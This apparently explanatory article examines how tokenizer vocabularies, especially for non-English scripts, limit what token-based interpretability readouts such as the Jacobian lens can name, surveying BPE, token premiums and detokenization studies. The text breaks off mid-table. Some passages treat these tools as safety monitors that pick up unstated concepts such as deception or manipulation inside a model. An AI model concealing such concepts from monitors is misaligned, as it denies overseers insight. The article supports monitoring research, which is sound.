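# How tokenization limits the concepts that interpretability tools can name

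## Tokens, vocabularies and the vectors that tools read

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. The numbers in between carry a lot of information, but people can't read them directly, so researchers build tools to translate them. Several of these tools translate them into tokens.

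A token is one entry in a model's vocabulary, a fixed list of words, word fragments and single bytes. Most recent vocabularies have between 100,000 and 260,000 entries, which have to cover every language, every script, computer code and emoji. Developers set the list before they train the model, and its coverage is uneven across languages. Many English words have their own entry, but few Amharic words do.

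The lopsidedness matters for safety work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a token-based tool in safety evaluations and read words such as *manipulation* and *fake* off a model's internal vectors, even where the model's output did not state them explicitly. Anyone building a safety monitor on such a tool needs to know which concepts the vocabulary has words for, and in which languages.

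### How a vocabulary gets built

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE). Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trace it back to a 1994 method for compressing files, which Sennrich and colleagues brought into machine translation in 2016 and which OpenAI's GPT-2 applied to raw bytes in 2019. It works like this:

1. A simple rule cuts a large body of text into chunks, roughly one word each, usually with the preceding space attached.
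2. The program writes every chunk as bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and those 256 are the first entries in the vocabulary.
3. It counts all pairs of neighbouring entries inside the chunks. The commonest pair becomes a new entry. (In English text, *t* followed by *h* is a likely early winner.)
4. It replaces that pair wherever it occurs, counts again, and carries on until the list reaches the planned length.

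To tokenize new text, the program replays the merges in the order in which it learned them.

A string gets its own token if it appeared often enough in the text that developers used to build the tokenizer, whatever the string means. English usually dominates that text, so common English words get their own tokens. The vocabulary also includes the 256 single bytes, so the tokenizer can encode anything the merges don't cover byte by byte, a method called byte fallback.

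*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main model families into two groups by how their tokenizers treat characters. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 merge bytes freely, so a token can hold part of a character. Gemma 1 to 3 and the first two Llama generations allow only whole characters in merged tokens and use single-byte tokens for text that no other token covers.

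### One word in English and in Hindi

The word *deception* has nine letters, and UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, gives each plain Latin letter one byte, so BPE starts from nine pieces. The merges might first join *i* to *o*, then *io* to *n*, then *t* to *ion*, because so many English words end in *-tion*. Each join reduces the number of pieces by one, so the word becomes a single token after eight joins.

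The Hindi word, धोखा (*dhokhā*), consists of four code points, the numbered units of the Unicode standard. They are a consonant, a vowel sign, another consonant and another vowel sign. UTF-8 stores each in three bytes.

| Code point | Sound | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ध | dh | E0 A4 A7 |
| ो | o | E0 A5 8B |
| ख | kh | E0 A4 96 |
| ा | ā | E0 A4 BE |

The word's four characters take up twelve bytes, which become twelve tokens if no merge applies. Eight merges rebuild the characters, and three more combine them into one token.

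A tool that answers with a single token may return only part of a character. The byte A7 on its own is not a character in any script, and the pair E0 A4 opens 64 different code points. Real tokenizers produce such fragments. Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-4, splits the nine code points of the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni"), into twelve tokens. The first token is E0 A4, which stands for nothing until the next token supplies the missing byte. Another token, which no reader could name, holds a complete vowel-cancelling mark plus the first two bytes of the following letter.

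Newer tokenizers treat Hindi and related languages much better than this worst case. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) gives a five-word Marathi sentence, meaning "I am going to the market today", that takes six tokens on o200k_base, the vocabulary OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hindi web text averages 6.10 bytes per token, or about two Devanagari characters, on the Qwen3.8 tokenizer. Fallback bytes made up only 0.12% of the tokens.

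So that tokenizer has mostly stopped splitting text into loose bytes, at least for Hindi, but it still splits words into fragments. Arimbur and colleagues also ran 59,676 Hindi words from a morphological dataset through o200k_base one at a time, and the words averaged 3.37 tokens each. The average would be lower for newspaper text, since a list like that contains rarer words, but the names of concepts are often fairly rare too.

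The fragments also don't line up with meaningful parts. Only 20% of the cuts that o200k_base makes inside those Hindi words fall on a boundary between morphemes, the smallest units that carry meaning, such as a stem or an ending. Cutting after every character would score 14%. The best tokenizer in the comparison, Sarvam-30B, which was built in India for Indian languages, reaches 34%.

### Why more text does not always help

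Regmi and colleagues found that developers having too little text did not explain these problems in their work on Nepali, which uses Devanagari as Hindi does. They had started from that explanation, which is the obvious one for both languages.

The cause was the rule in step 1, which in GPT-2 treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode classes vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule splits धोखा at each vowel sign, producing four chunks. Merges never cross a chunk boundary, so the word always takes at least four tokens, no matter what text the developers train the tokenizer on.

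To measure the effect of the letters-only rule, Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers that differed only in whether they counted marks as part of a word. Both had 65,536 entries and were trained on the same 2,000 megabytes of text. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the letters-only rule and 1.58 with the repaired rule. They then varied the Nepali share of the text from 5% to 95%, which changed tokens per word by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the repaired rule. If a shortage of Nepali text were causing the high count under the letters-only rule, adding more should have changed it by much more than 1.7%.

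OpenAI's o200k_base already has the repaired rule, but Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only version in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that they could classify. The repair isn't sufficient. DeepSeek-V3 treats marks correctly but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to how little Devanagari its training text contained.

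To test whether the bad rule also makes for a worse model, they trained small models of 268 million parameters. At equal compute, the model with the repaired tokenizer predicted unseen Nepali text 4.43% better, measured in bits per byte. Most of that advantage came from fitting more text into the same number of tokens. When they trained the other model on the same amount of text, which took 1.59 times the compute, the gap shrank to 0.65%. That difference is too small to rely on with only one training run per condition.

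### What each language pays

The tokenization premium measures the disadvantage as the ratio of the tokens a language needs to the tokens English needs for the same content. Arimbur and colleagues computed it for 25 combinations of Indian language and script, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, made a similar comparison for African languages on eleven tokenizers and found a premium in all 209 combinations of language and tokenizer.

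| Language or script | cl100k_base (GPT-4) | o200k_base (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | A tokenizer with better coverage | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
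| Amharic (Ethiopic script) | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 (Gemma 4) | Somide |
| N'Ko (West African script) | 8.82 | 8.92 | 5.96 (Qwen 3) | Somide |

Figures for older tokenizers overstate the current disparity for the bigger languages. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025) counted about 50 cl100k_base tokens per sentence for languages in Latin script and 357 for Burmese script. OpenAI's newer o200k_base has twice as many entries, which helps a script only if the new entries include it. Its premium is two thirds lower for Hindi but slightly higher for Santali and N'Ko.

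The number of tokens in an Odia word depends heavily on which tokenizer a developer picks. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), the average Odia word takes 13.60 tokens on Qwen3-8B and 16.78 on Llama-3.1-8B, both at or near pure byte fallback. It takes 4.13 with a vocabulary of about 131,000 entries that covers Indian scripts better.

Some current tokenizers still handle whole scripts this way. Zhang and colleagues counted what share of all tokens were fallback bytes on three tokenizers from 2026:

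| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.12% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Burmese | 6.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Lao | 16.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Armenian | 9.8% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

They conclude that all three tokenizers encode most characters of the last five languages byte by byte. That fits MiniMax and MiniCPM5, but it doesn't fit Qwen3.8 very well except for Amharic. Burmese, for example, averages 4.22 bytes per token on Qwen3.8, which is more than a whole character. Thai is a check on the idea that some scripts are just hard to tokenize, because fallback bytes make up 13.4% of its tokens on MiniMax but 0.29% on MiniCPM5, which has the smaller vocabulary.

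Latin script removes most, but not all, of the penalty. On o200k_base, Somide's premiums for African languages in Latin script range from 1.35 for Hausa to 2.26 for Zulu. Zulu, Xhosa (2.22), Shona (2.15) and Oromo (2.10) are at the upper end. These languages are agglutinative, meaning they build long words by stringing together prefixes and suffixes. The same stem appears in many long words, each too rare for the tokenizer to learn a merge for it. Less agglutinative languages, such as Igbo (1.42) and Wolof (1.52), have lower premiums.

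These figures need some caution because Somide divides tokens per word in one language by tokens per word in English, and a single Zulu word can express what takes a clause in English. Zulu therefore needs fewer words for the same content, and the ratio overstates its premium. Spelling conventions also affect the ratio. Sesotho (1.40) is related to Zulu but writes many prefixes as separate words where Zulu attaches them. Somide acknowledges the problem with word counts and reports the pattern as an observation that nobody has yet measured properly. Arimbur and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing total tokens for the same sentences.

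A high premium doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at the language. Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks in 15 African languages and found no correlation (r = 0.04). Amharic takes 7.36 times as many tokens as English and scored 59%, while Wolof takes 1.52 times as many and scored 37%. Somide's explanation is that accuracy follows the amount of training text, and that Amharic has more of it than Wolof. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out that tokenization does some harm of its own, and the benchmarks don't include N'Ko. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to use the premium as a measure of how scarce a language's training data is.

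### Where tokens meet the model's internals

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At every position in the text the model keeps one such vector and updates it layer by layer. This is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

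The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. Adding it gives the vector $h'_\ell$, which the MLP term (from "multi-layer perceptron", a small network) transforms at each position separately. Because layers only add to the vector, the vector at any depth is the starting vector, which encodes little more than the current token, plus everything the layers so far have added.

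At the end, the model has to turn its last vector into scores for possible next tokens. It does this with the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of token $w$ is the inner product of its row $u_w$ with the last vector:

$$s_w = u_w \cdot h_{\mathrm{final}}$$

Each token's row gives it a direction, and the more the vector points in that direction, the more likely the model is to produce the token. When the tokenizer splits a word, each piece has a row but the whole word does not.

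Byte tokens also have rows, and those rows are well trained. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fallback bytes make up only 0.15% to 0.27% of Qwen3.8's pretraining tokens under ordinary mixtures of text. But there are so few distinct bytes that a typical one would appear about 700 million times in a training run of 36 trillion tokens, the size Qwen's developers reported for Qwen3. A byte's row still doesn't stand for a concept, because every character that contains the byte shares it.

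Four kinds of tool work on residual-stream vectors. A token-indexed readout, such as the logit lens or Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens (J-lens), describes a vector by ranking the tokens of the vocabulary. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding, removing or exchanging directions in its internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector as a sum of a few of its many thousands of features, and another language model usually writes a short label for each feature. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal vectors to detect one property.

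The readouts leave out concepts that have no token of their own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains why for the J-lens. Each token has its own direction in the middle layers too, and its rank depends on the inner product with that direction, so a concept without a token has no direction and cannot be ranked. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that many important concepts take more than one token, and propose extensions for words and phrases.

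### Represented, detected, named

A model may have a concept that an interpretability tool doesn't show. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone could identify across different contexts, and say it need not have a natural human description. A model can therefore have a concept for which no language has a word, let alone a token.

A model *represents* a concept if some pattern in its internal vectors tracks the concept and altering that pattern changes the related behaviour. A tool *detects* a concept if its output reliably differs depending on whether the concept is present. A tool *names* a concept if a reader who did not already suspect the concept could identify it from a word or phrase in the output.

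A probe for deception detects the concept but doesn't name it, because the researchers supplied the name when they collected examples of deception to train it on. They couldn't have used this method to find a concept they hadn't thought of. Detection also doesn't establish that the model represents the concept, since a probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information, which the model may not use. A tool can even detect a concept and misname it, as when an SAE feature responds to every deceptive passage in a collection but is labeled as a feature for legal documents.

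Suppose a model reads a Hindi conversation in which someone is lying, and it represents the deception. A readout might return the English token *deception*, which names the concept in a language nobody in the conversation used. It might instead return fragments of धोखा. A Hindi speaker could perhaps guess the word from two whole syllables, but not from the bytes E0 A4. The fragments' scores might still track the deception closely enough for a program to raise an alarm, though nobody reading the list could tell what the alarm was about.

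## How models assemble the meaning of a word split into several tokens

A token-indexed readout can't rank a word that the tokenizer has split, but this may be a limitation of the readout alone. If the model combines the pieces into one vector for the whole word, a better tool could translate that vector. Otherwise, a tool that reads one vector at a time has no whole-word vector to translate.

Researchers call the process of combining a word's tokens detokenization. Language models process text from left to right, so the word's last token is the first position where the model can combine information from all of them. In the standard account, attention in the early layers brings information from the earlier tokens to that position, MLP layers turn it into a vector for the whole word, and information about the individual tokens fades.

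Tokenizers can cut English words as arbitrarily as Hindi ones. Llama 2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. It splits *Hawaii* into two tokens but *hawaii* into four.

### Traces of the pieces fade

The fading was one of the first signs of the process. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at a word's last token stores a list of the earlier tokens. They trained linear probes on the residual streams of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe took the vector at one position and predicted a nearby token, from three positions back to one position ahead.

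At the last token of a name such as *Star Wars*, the probes' accuracy at identifying both that token and the earlier ones dropped sharply in the early layers. Accuracy did not drop this way at *Star* or at ordinary tokens. Words that the tokenizer had split showed the same pattern as names.

A drop in probe accuracy means the word's tokens have become harder to recover from the vector. The model may be overwriting them, but the drop doesn't show that it replaces them with the word's meaning.

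Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for finding a model's implicit vocabulary, the multi-token words and phrases that it treats as units. For a stretch of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_0(q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\left[w_1(t)\,d_1(t) + w_2(t)\,d_2(t)\right]}{2n+1}$$

Here $d_k(t)$ is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. The probe reads the vector at position $t$ and predicts the token $k$ places back, where $k = 0$ is the token at $t$ itself. The weight $w_k(t)$ is +1 if that token lies inside the stretch and −1 if it comes before the stretch. For example, Llama 2 splits *Calgary* into *Cal*, *g* and *ary*. If *Cal* becomes harder to recover from the vector at *g*, the score of the full word rises and the score of the stretch *g* + *ary* falls, because *Cal* comes before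 that stretch.

They used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into stretches and kept the multi-token ones that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 stretches, of which 44.9% were real multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b, it produced about 900, of which only 5% were. The method found under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles for Llama-2-7b and 0.1% for Llama-3-8b.

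Feucht and colleagues attribute the low Llama-3 figure to the model's vocabulary, which is four times larger and so leaves fewer ordinary words to assemble. Llama-3's list does contain longer units, such as *gold medalists* and *thank you for your understanding*. But nobody has a correct list of a model's units to check this one against, and with recall this low, the score is more useful as evidence for a mechanism than as a way to list what a model knows.

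### Recovering the whole word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether a model represents the whole word. It took words that have their own token, split them at random into two to five pieces, so that *cats* might become *ca* and *ts*, and fed the pieces to Llama2-7B. It compared the vector at the last piece with the input embeddings, which are the model's starting vectors for each token in its vocabulary. At layer 15 of 32, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest match in at least one layer. With typos instead of clean splits, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

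Words that never had their own token are the more important case, but this test can't handle them because they have no embedding to compare with. So Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a fresh prompt and has the model describe it. Their prompt asked the model to repeat a word, but replaced the word with the vector from its last token. Using vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model spelled out the full word, with all its tokens in order, in 64% of cases. Counting words it spelled out from any layer raised that to 77.4%.

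They then used the assembled vectors to add multi-token words to the model's vocabulary. For each word, they took the vector from the earliest layer where Patchscopes had worked and used linear maps to convert it into a new input row and a new output row. They kept the model's own weights frozen and describe the method as needing no finetuning, but they did train two extra matrices to adjust the new rows.

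| Next-token accuracy, all words | English Wikipedia | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| New rows from assembled vectors | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| New rows from averaging the pieces | 47.3% | 21.1% |

The Arabic column is the study's best evidence that the assembled vector holds something the pieces lack. If the meaning of an Arabic word were just the sum of its fragments, averaging them should have worked much better. But the experiment added only Arabic words that occurred at least 50 times in the test text, so it didn't test rare ones.

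### What happens in the early layers

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the model uses attention to gather a word's pieces, then retrieves the whole word from its MLP layers. In Llama2-7B, the last piece of a two-token word attended to the first piece unusually strongly in layers 1 and 2, and unusually weakly in many later layers. Deleting the few MLP updates that matched the whole word reduced recovery of artificially split words from 85% to 18%.

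The deletions also made the model worse at using the word. The researchers split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered 88% correctly with no deletions. Accuracy fell to 74% when they deleted random MLP updates and to 41% when they deleted the updates that matched the country's name.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) confirmed the two stages in twelve models from eight families. They scored each artificially split word by how closely its late-layer vector matched the vector for the same word as a single token. They then compared pairs of words that share a piece. For example, *poor*, split as *po* + *or*, scored 0.91, while *error*, split as *err* + *or*, scored 0.48.

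When two words share their last piece, the difference between them has to come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Copying the layer-1 attention output from the run on the successful word into the run on the failed word moved the result 53% of the way toward the successful word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the layer-1 MLP output moved it 53%.

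They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the dictionary. When they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, and they conclude that the MLP does not look up discrete entries. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling an output that the MLP has already computed could give a smooth curve even if the MLP had looked it up. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as a "soft" one that combines several vectors, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

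When *advanced* is split into *ad* + *vanced*, the model still predicts continuations such as *technology*, as it does for the intact word. The split *advance* + *d* follows the structure of the word, but it fails. The model predicts *raft* and *iet*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. This is only one example, but it suggests that a tokenizer with cleaner morpheme boundaries would not automatically make assembly easier.

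Words split into more tokens take a few more layers to assemble. In Llama2-7B, assembly was 80% complete by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words, with the middle tokens relaying information from the first. Models with the older absolute position encoding needed 5 to 10 layers, while those with rotary encoding, which Llama uses, needed 1 to 5. A readout applied before assembly is complete would capture only part of the word's meaning.

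### Heads that copy whole words

If models build whole-word vectors, later computation should use them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for attention heads that move such vectors. Attention heads are the parallel units in an attention layer, and each copies information between positions in its own way. Earlier research had found heads that copy repeated text one token at a time.

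Their test used words such as *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The prompt was a string of random tokens, then *waxwing*, then the same string again, so that the expected next word was *waxwing*. They took each attention head's output at the position just before the second *w* and inserted it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. Then they checked whether *ax* became more likely after *w*. A head that copies single tokens would promote only *w*, so a head that promotes *ax* from a position before *w* is probably copying the whole word.

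They found such heads in all four models they tested, mostly in the early-to-middle layers, and these heads usually attended to the last piece of a word. When random tokens replaced a real word, the strongest effect was at least three times smaller. So a model can carry information about a whole multi-token word before it writes the first piece, which is when detecting that information would be most useful for monitoring.

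Disabling these concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at copying nonsense. Disabling the token-copying heads did the reverse. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it should have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the model with the least training.

The heads' outputs also seem to be independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 heads while Llama-2-7b translated *child* from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for *child*. The outputs therefore represented something closer to a meaning than to a spelling, although the researchers expect these representations to be biased toward English, the main language of the models' training text.

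### Single characters and other scripts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English words split into two or three tokens. Words in other languages, such as Odia, can take many more, so it isn't clear that the same process would work for them.

English text cut into single characters is a partial substitute. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form. They counted how many of the usual tokens appeared among the five nearest matches to the internal vectors, using the best layer for each model.

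| Model | Usual tokens recovered | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 |

Removing the recovered words' directions from the early layers lowered accuracy in all three models, as did blocking attention between characters of the same token. This suggests that the models use the rebuilt words. But Qwen recovers fewer of them than Llama and loses far less accuracy. Either Qwen doesn't need many of its usual word vectors, or it builds them in a form that this readout doesn't detect. Yang and colleagues found no single design difference that explains the gap between model families.

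Arabic makes the problem harder in another way. It builds words by interleaving a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels, so a tokenizer can't separate the two with a single cut. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) reports that GPT-4 produces correct forms of invented Arabic words even though its tokens line up badly with Arabic morphemes. An invented word can't be in any stored lexicon, so the model must be able to compose forms as well as retrieve them. But this evidence comes from GPT-4's output, so it doesn't show whether the model ever represents the new word as one vector.

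There is little direct evidence on scripts that tokenizers break into bytes, and some of it is weaker than it looks. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) uses a token that prints as "Ø³" as an example of Llama-3.2 breaking up Arabic letters, but this token is the whole letter س. The two symbols are how the tokenizer displays the bytes D8 B3, which are the letter's complete encoding.

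In the broadest test so far, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (*Defragmenting Language Models*, 2026) applied the method of Kaplan and colleagues to 14 languages, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that models assemble words in stages. For example, the name *Layla* is split into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The partial word *Lay* appears at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name appears at the last piece in the fifth layer. They saw such partial words in languages from English to Gujarati.

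They then added the recovered words to the vocabulary. In most languages with non-Latin scripts, rows built from the assembled vectors worked better than every alternative they tried, including averages of the pieces. In Latin-script languages, averaging the pieces worked best. Adding partial words as well shortened Odia and Burmese text substantially, with only minor further losses in accuracy. This tokenizer splits Odia into almost ten times as many tokens as English, and Burmese into nine times as many, so models can evidently build usable vectors even from very small fragments. The candidates were again fairly common words, occurring at least five times in the sample.

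Languages that need more tokens don't always get worse assembled vectors. Amharic needs 4.1 times as many tokens as English on the Qwen3 tokenizer, fewer than Gujarati (6.8) or Odia (9.8), yet its assembled vectors performed worse than theirs. Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho, which use Latin script and need even fewer tokens, also did badly. Qwen3 doesn't officially support any of these three languages, and Mehta and colleagues suspect that the model's internal vectors are weaker in languages it wasn't explicitly trained on. If they're right, scarce training data limits assembly more than heavy splitting does, at least in this model.

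Splitting words into tokens still uses up some of a model's layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages with a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each. They traced the models' computations with transcoders, feature dictionaries that imitate the MLP layers. The tokenizer still split Arabic words into small fragments, and the models used the layers up to layer 3 mostly to put them back together. That is a large share of models with 4 or 12 layers, and a bigger model would have more layers left for other work.

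### Where a better tool would not help

For common words, it seems mostly true that the model holds each concept as one unit and only the tool needs fixing, provided the tool reads the right position and layer.

The position matters because of names like *Space Needle*. After *Space*, the text could continue with *Jam* or *Station*, so no tool could find the Seattle tower in a vector that the model computed before reading *Needle*. Earlier work that Feucht and colleagues cite found the facts about the tower concentrated at the last token of its name, *le*. Context can help a model identify a name sooner, so it may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after *The*, *E* and *iff*. A monitor that reads every position will still produce misleading answers at many of them, for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary.

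Rare words are a harder case. Kaplan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces using the vector at the last token. It reached 89% accuracy, but many of the real words it rejected were rare or complex, such as *Unitarianism*. Mehta and colleagues recovered a smaller share of words when they used a larger body of text, which contains more rare words. Names of obscure people and invented towns remain largely untested, because the model had already answered a factual question correctly about each name in the erasure study.

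A model may have assembled a word even when the test fails to recover it. When Mehta and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, recovery generally improved with size but dipped at 4 billion parameters. They inspected 40 words in Gujarati and 40 in Odia, and found that the 4-billion model often wrote reasoning or other free text instead of repeating the word as prompted. Recovery probably fell because the model did not follow the prompt. The 22.6% of words that Kaplan and colleagues never recovered therefore includes both words the model failed to assemble and words the method failed to extract.

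If a model can repeat a word from a vector, the vector determines the word's spelling but may not carry its meaning. For example, a model could spell out an unfamiliar surname without having any information about the person. The experiment with capital cities is better evidence of meaning, but it used countries whose names are common enough to have their own token.

Busigin and Pinter offer a possible warning signal for failed assembly. A simple probe on the vector at a word's last piece in layer 2 of Llama2-7B ranked well-assembled words above badly assembled ones 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in running text. The comparison left out the middle 60% of cases, which would be harder. It also covered only English words that have a single-token form, because the method needs that form as a reference. This excluded the rare names and technical terms for which a monitor would most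 need a warning.

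## What a ranked list of tokens can and cannot say

Even after a model has combined a word's tokens into one vector, a token-indexed readout can describe that vector only with entries from the vocabulary. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) are all readouts of this kind. They treat the middle layers differently, but they all end by applying the unembedding matrix.

### Three lenses

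Each lens takes the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ, maps it to something like a last-layer vector, and applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit lens:}\quad & W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\\
\text{J-lens:}\quad & W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)
\end{aligned}$$

Here norm is the model's own rescaling step. The logit lens leaves the vector unchanged, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. This works well near the output but badly in earlier layers. The tuned lens instead applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, trained at each layer to make the scores match the model's final prediction.

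The J-lens uses a derivative. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to the vector at position $t$ would change the last-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$, and then average:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{passages},\; t \le t'}\; \frac{\partial\, h_{\mathrm{final}}(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens. This is meant to cancel what is peculiar to any one passage and leave the words that a vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

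The three lenses differ most on prompts with a hidden step, which the model has to work out but doesn't write down. In one example, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer *red*. From the lower layers to the upper ones, the J-lens's top-ranked token changed from *color* to *Mars* to *red*. The logit lens found *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers but returned fragments such as *vah* and *valea* lower down. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38% of the model's depth onward, with *Mars* further down the list if it appeared at all. Its training rewards it for predicting the answer early, which is unhelpful for studying the intermediate steps.

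Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts like this one, and the J-lens recovered the hidden step most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. In roughly the first third of the model, all three lenses gave mostly noise.

Why an average of derivatives should work at all is still in dispute. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if a model's vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, $J_\ell$ would be the slope of the best linear prediction of its future last-layer vectors. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real vectors are far from Gaussian. They write the effect of the average on a direction $v$ of length one as a product:

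$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor is the average size of the change that a nudge along $v$ causes in the last layer. The other two, each between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that change is across token positions and across contexts. On four open models, the directions that the J-lens favours scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

Ostrow and colleagues' account seems more useful because it predicts which concepts the J-lens will miss. If a concept affects the output very differently across contexts, its effects partly cancel in the average, even if its name is a single token.

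### Does the J-lens work on other models?

Anthropic researchers developed the J-lens, and the company invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) also reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 passages for the average. His group reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and on typos. He also counts a word-association test as a success, even though the scores look poor, because the test accepted only one correct word per question. The results on planning in poetry and on arithmetic did not replicate, and he thinks this could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

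Nanda is persuaded that the J-lens gives access to a kind of working memory, but he expects it to miss things and produce many false positives. He would use it to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and would want other evidence to confirm them.

The Jacobian lens may need changes for unusual model designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied it to two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Treating each model as one very long transformer produced unusable readouts, but taking the derivative of a different later state fixed the problem.

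In a hobbyist's test on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is not surprising, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The test is weak evidence about the much larger models people would want to monitor, because these two have only 124 million and 355 million parameters and the test didn't look for hidden steps.

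### No row, no name

A toy model shows where the vocabulary comes in. Its vectors have two numbers and its vocabulary has four tokens. The middle-layer vector is $h = (1, 2)$, and $J$ happens to swap the two numbers, so $Jh = (2, 1)$. Without the rescaling step, the scores are:

| Token | Row | Logit lens: row · (1, 2) | J-lens: row · (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *black* | (3, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
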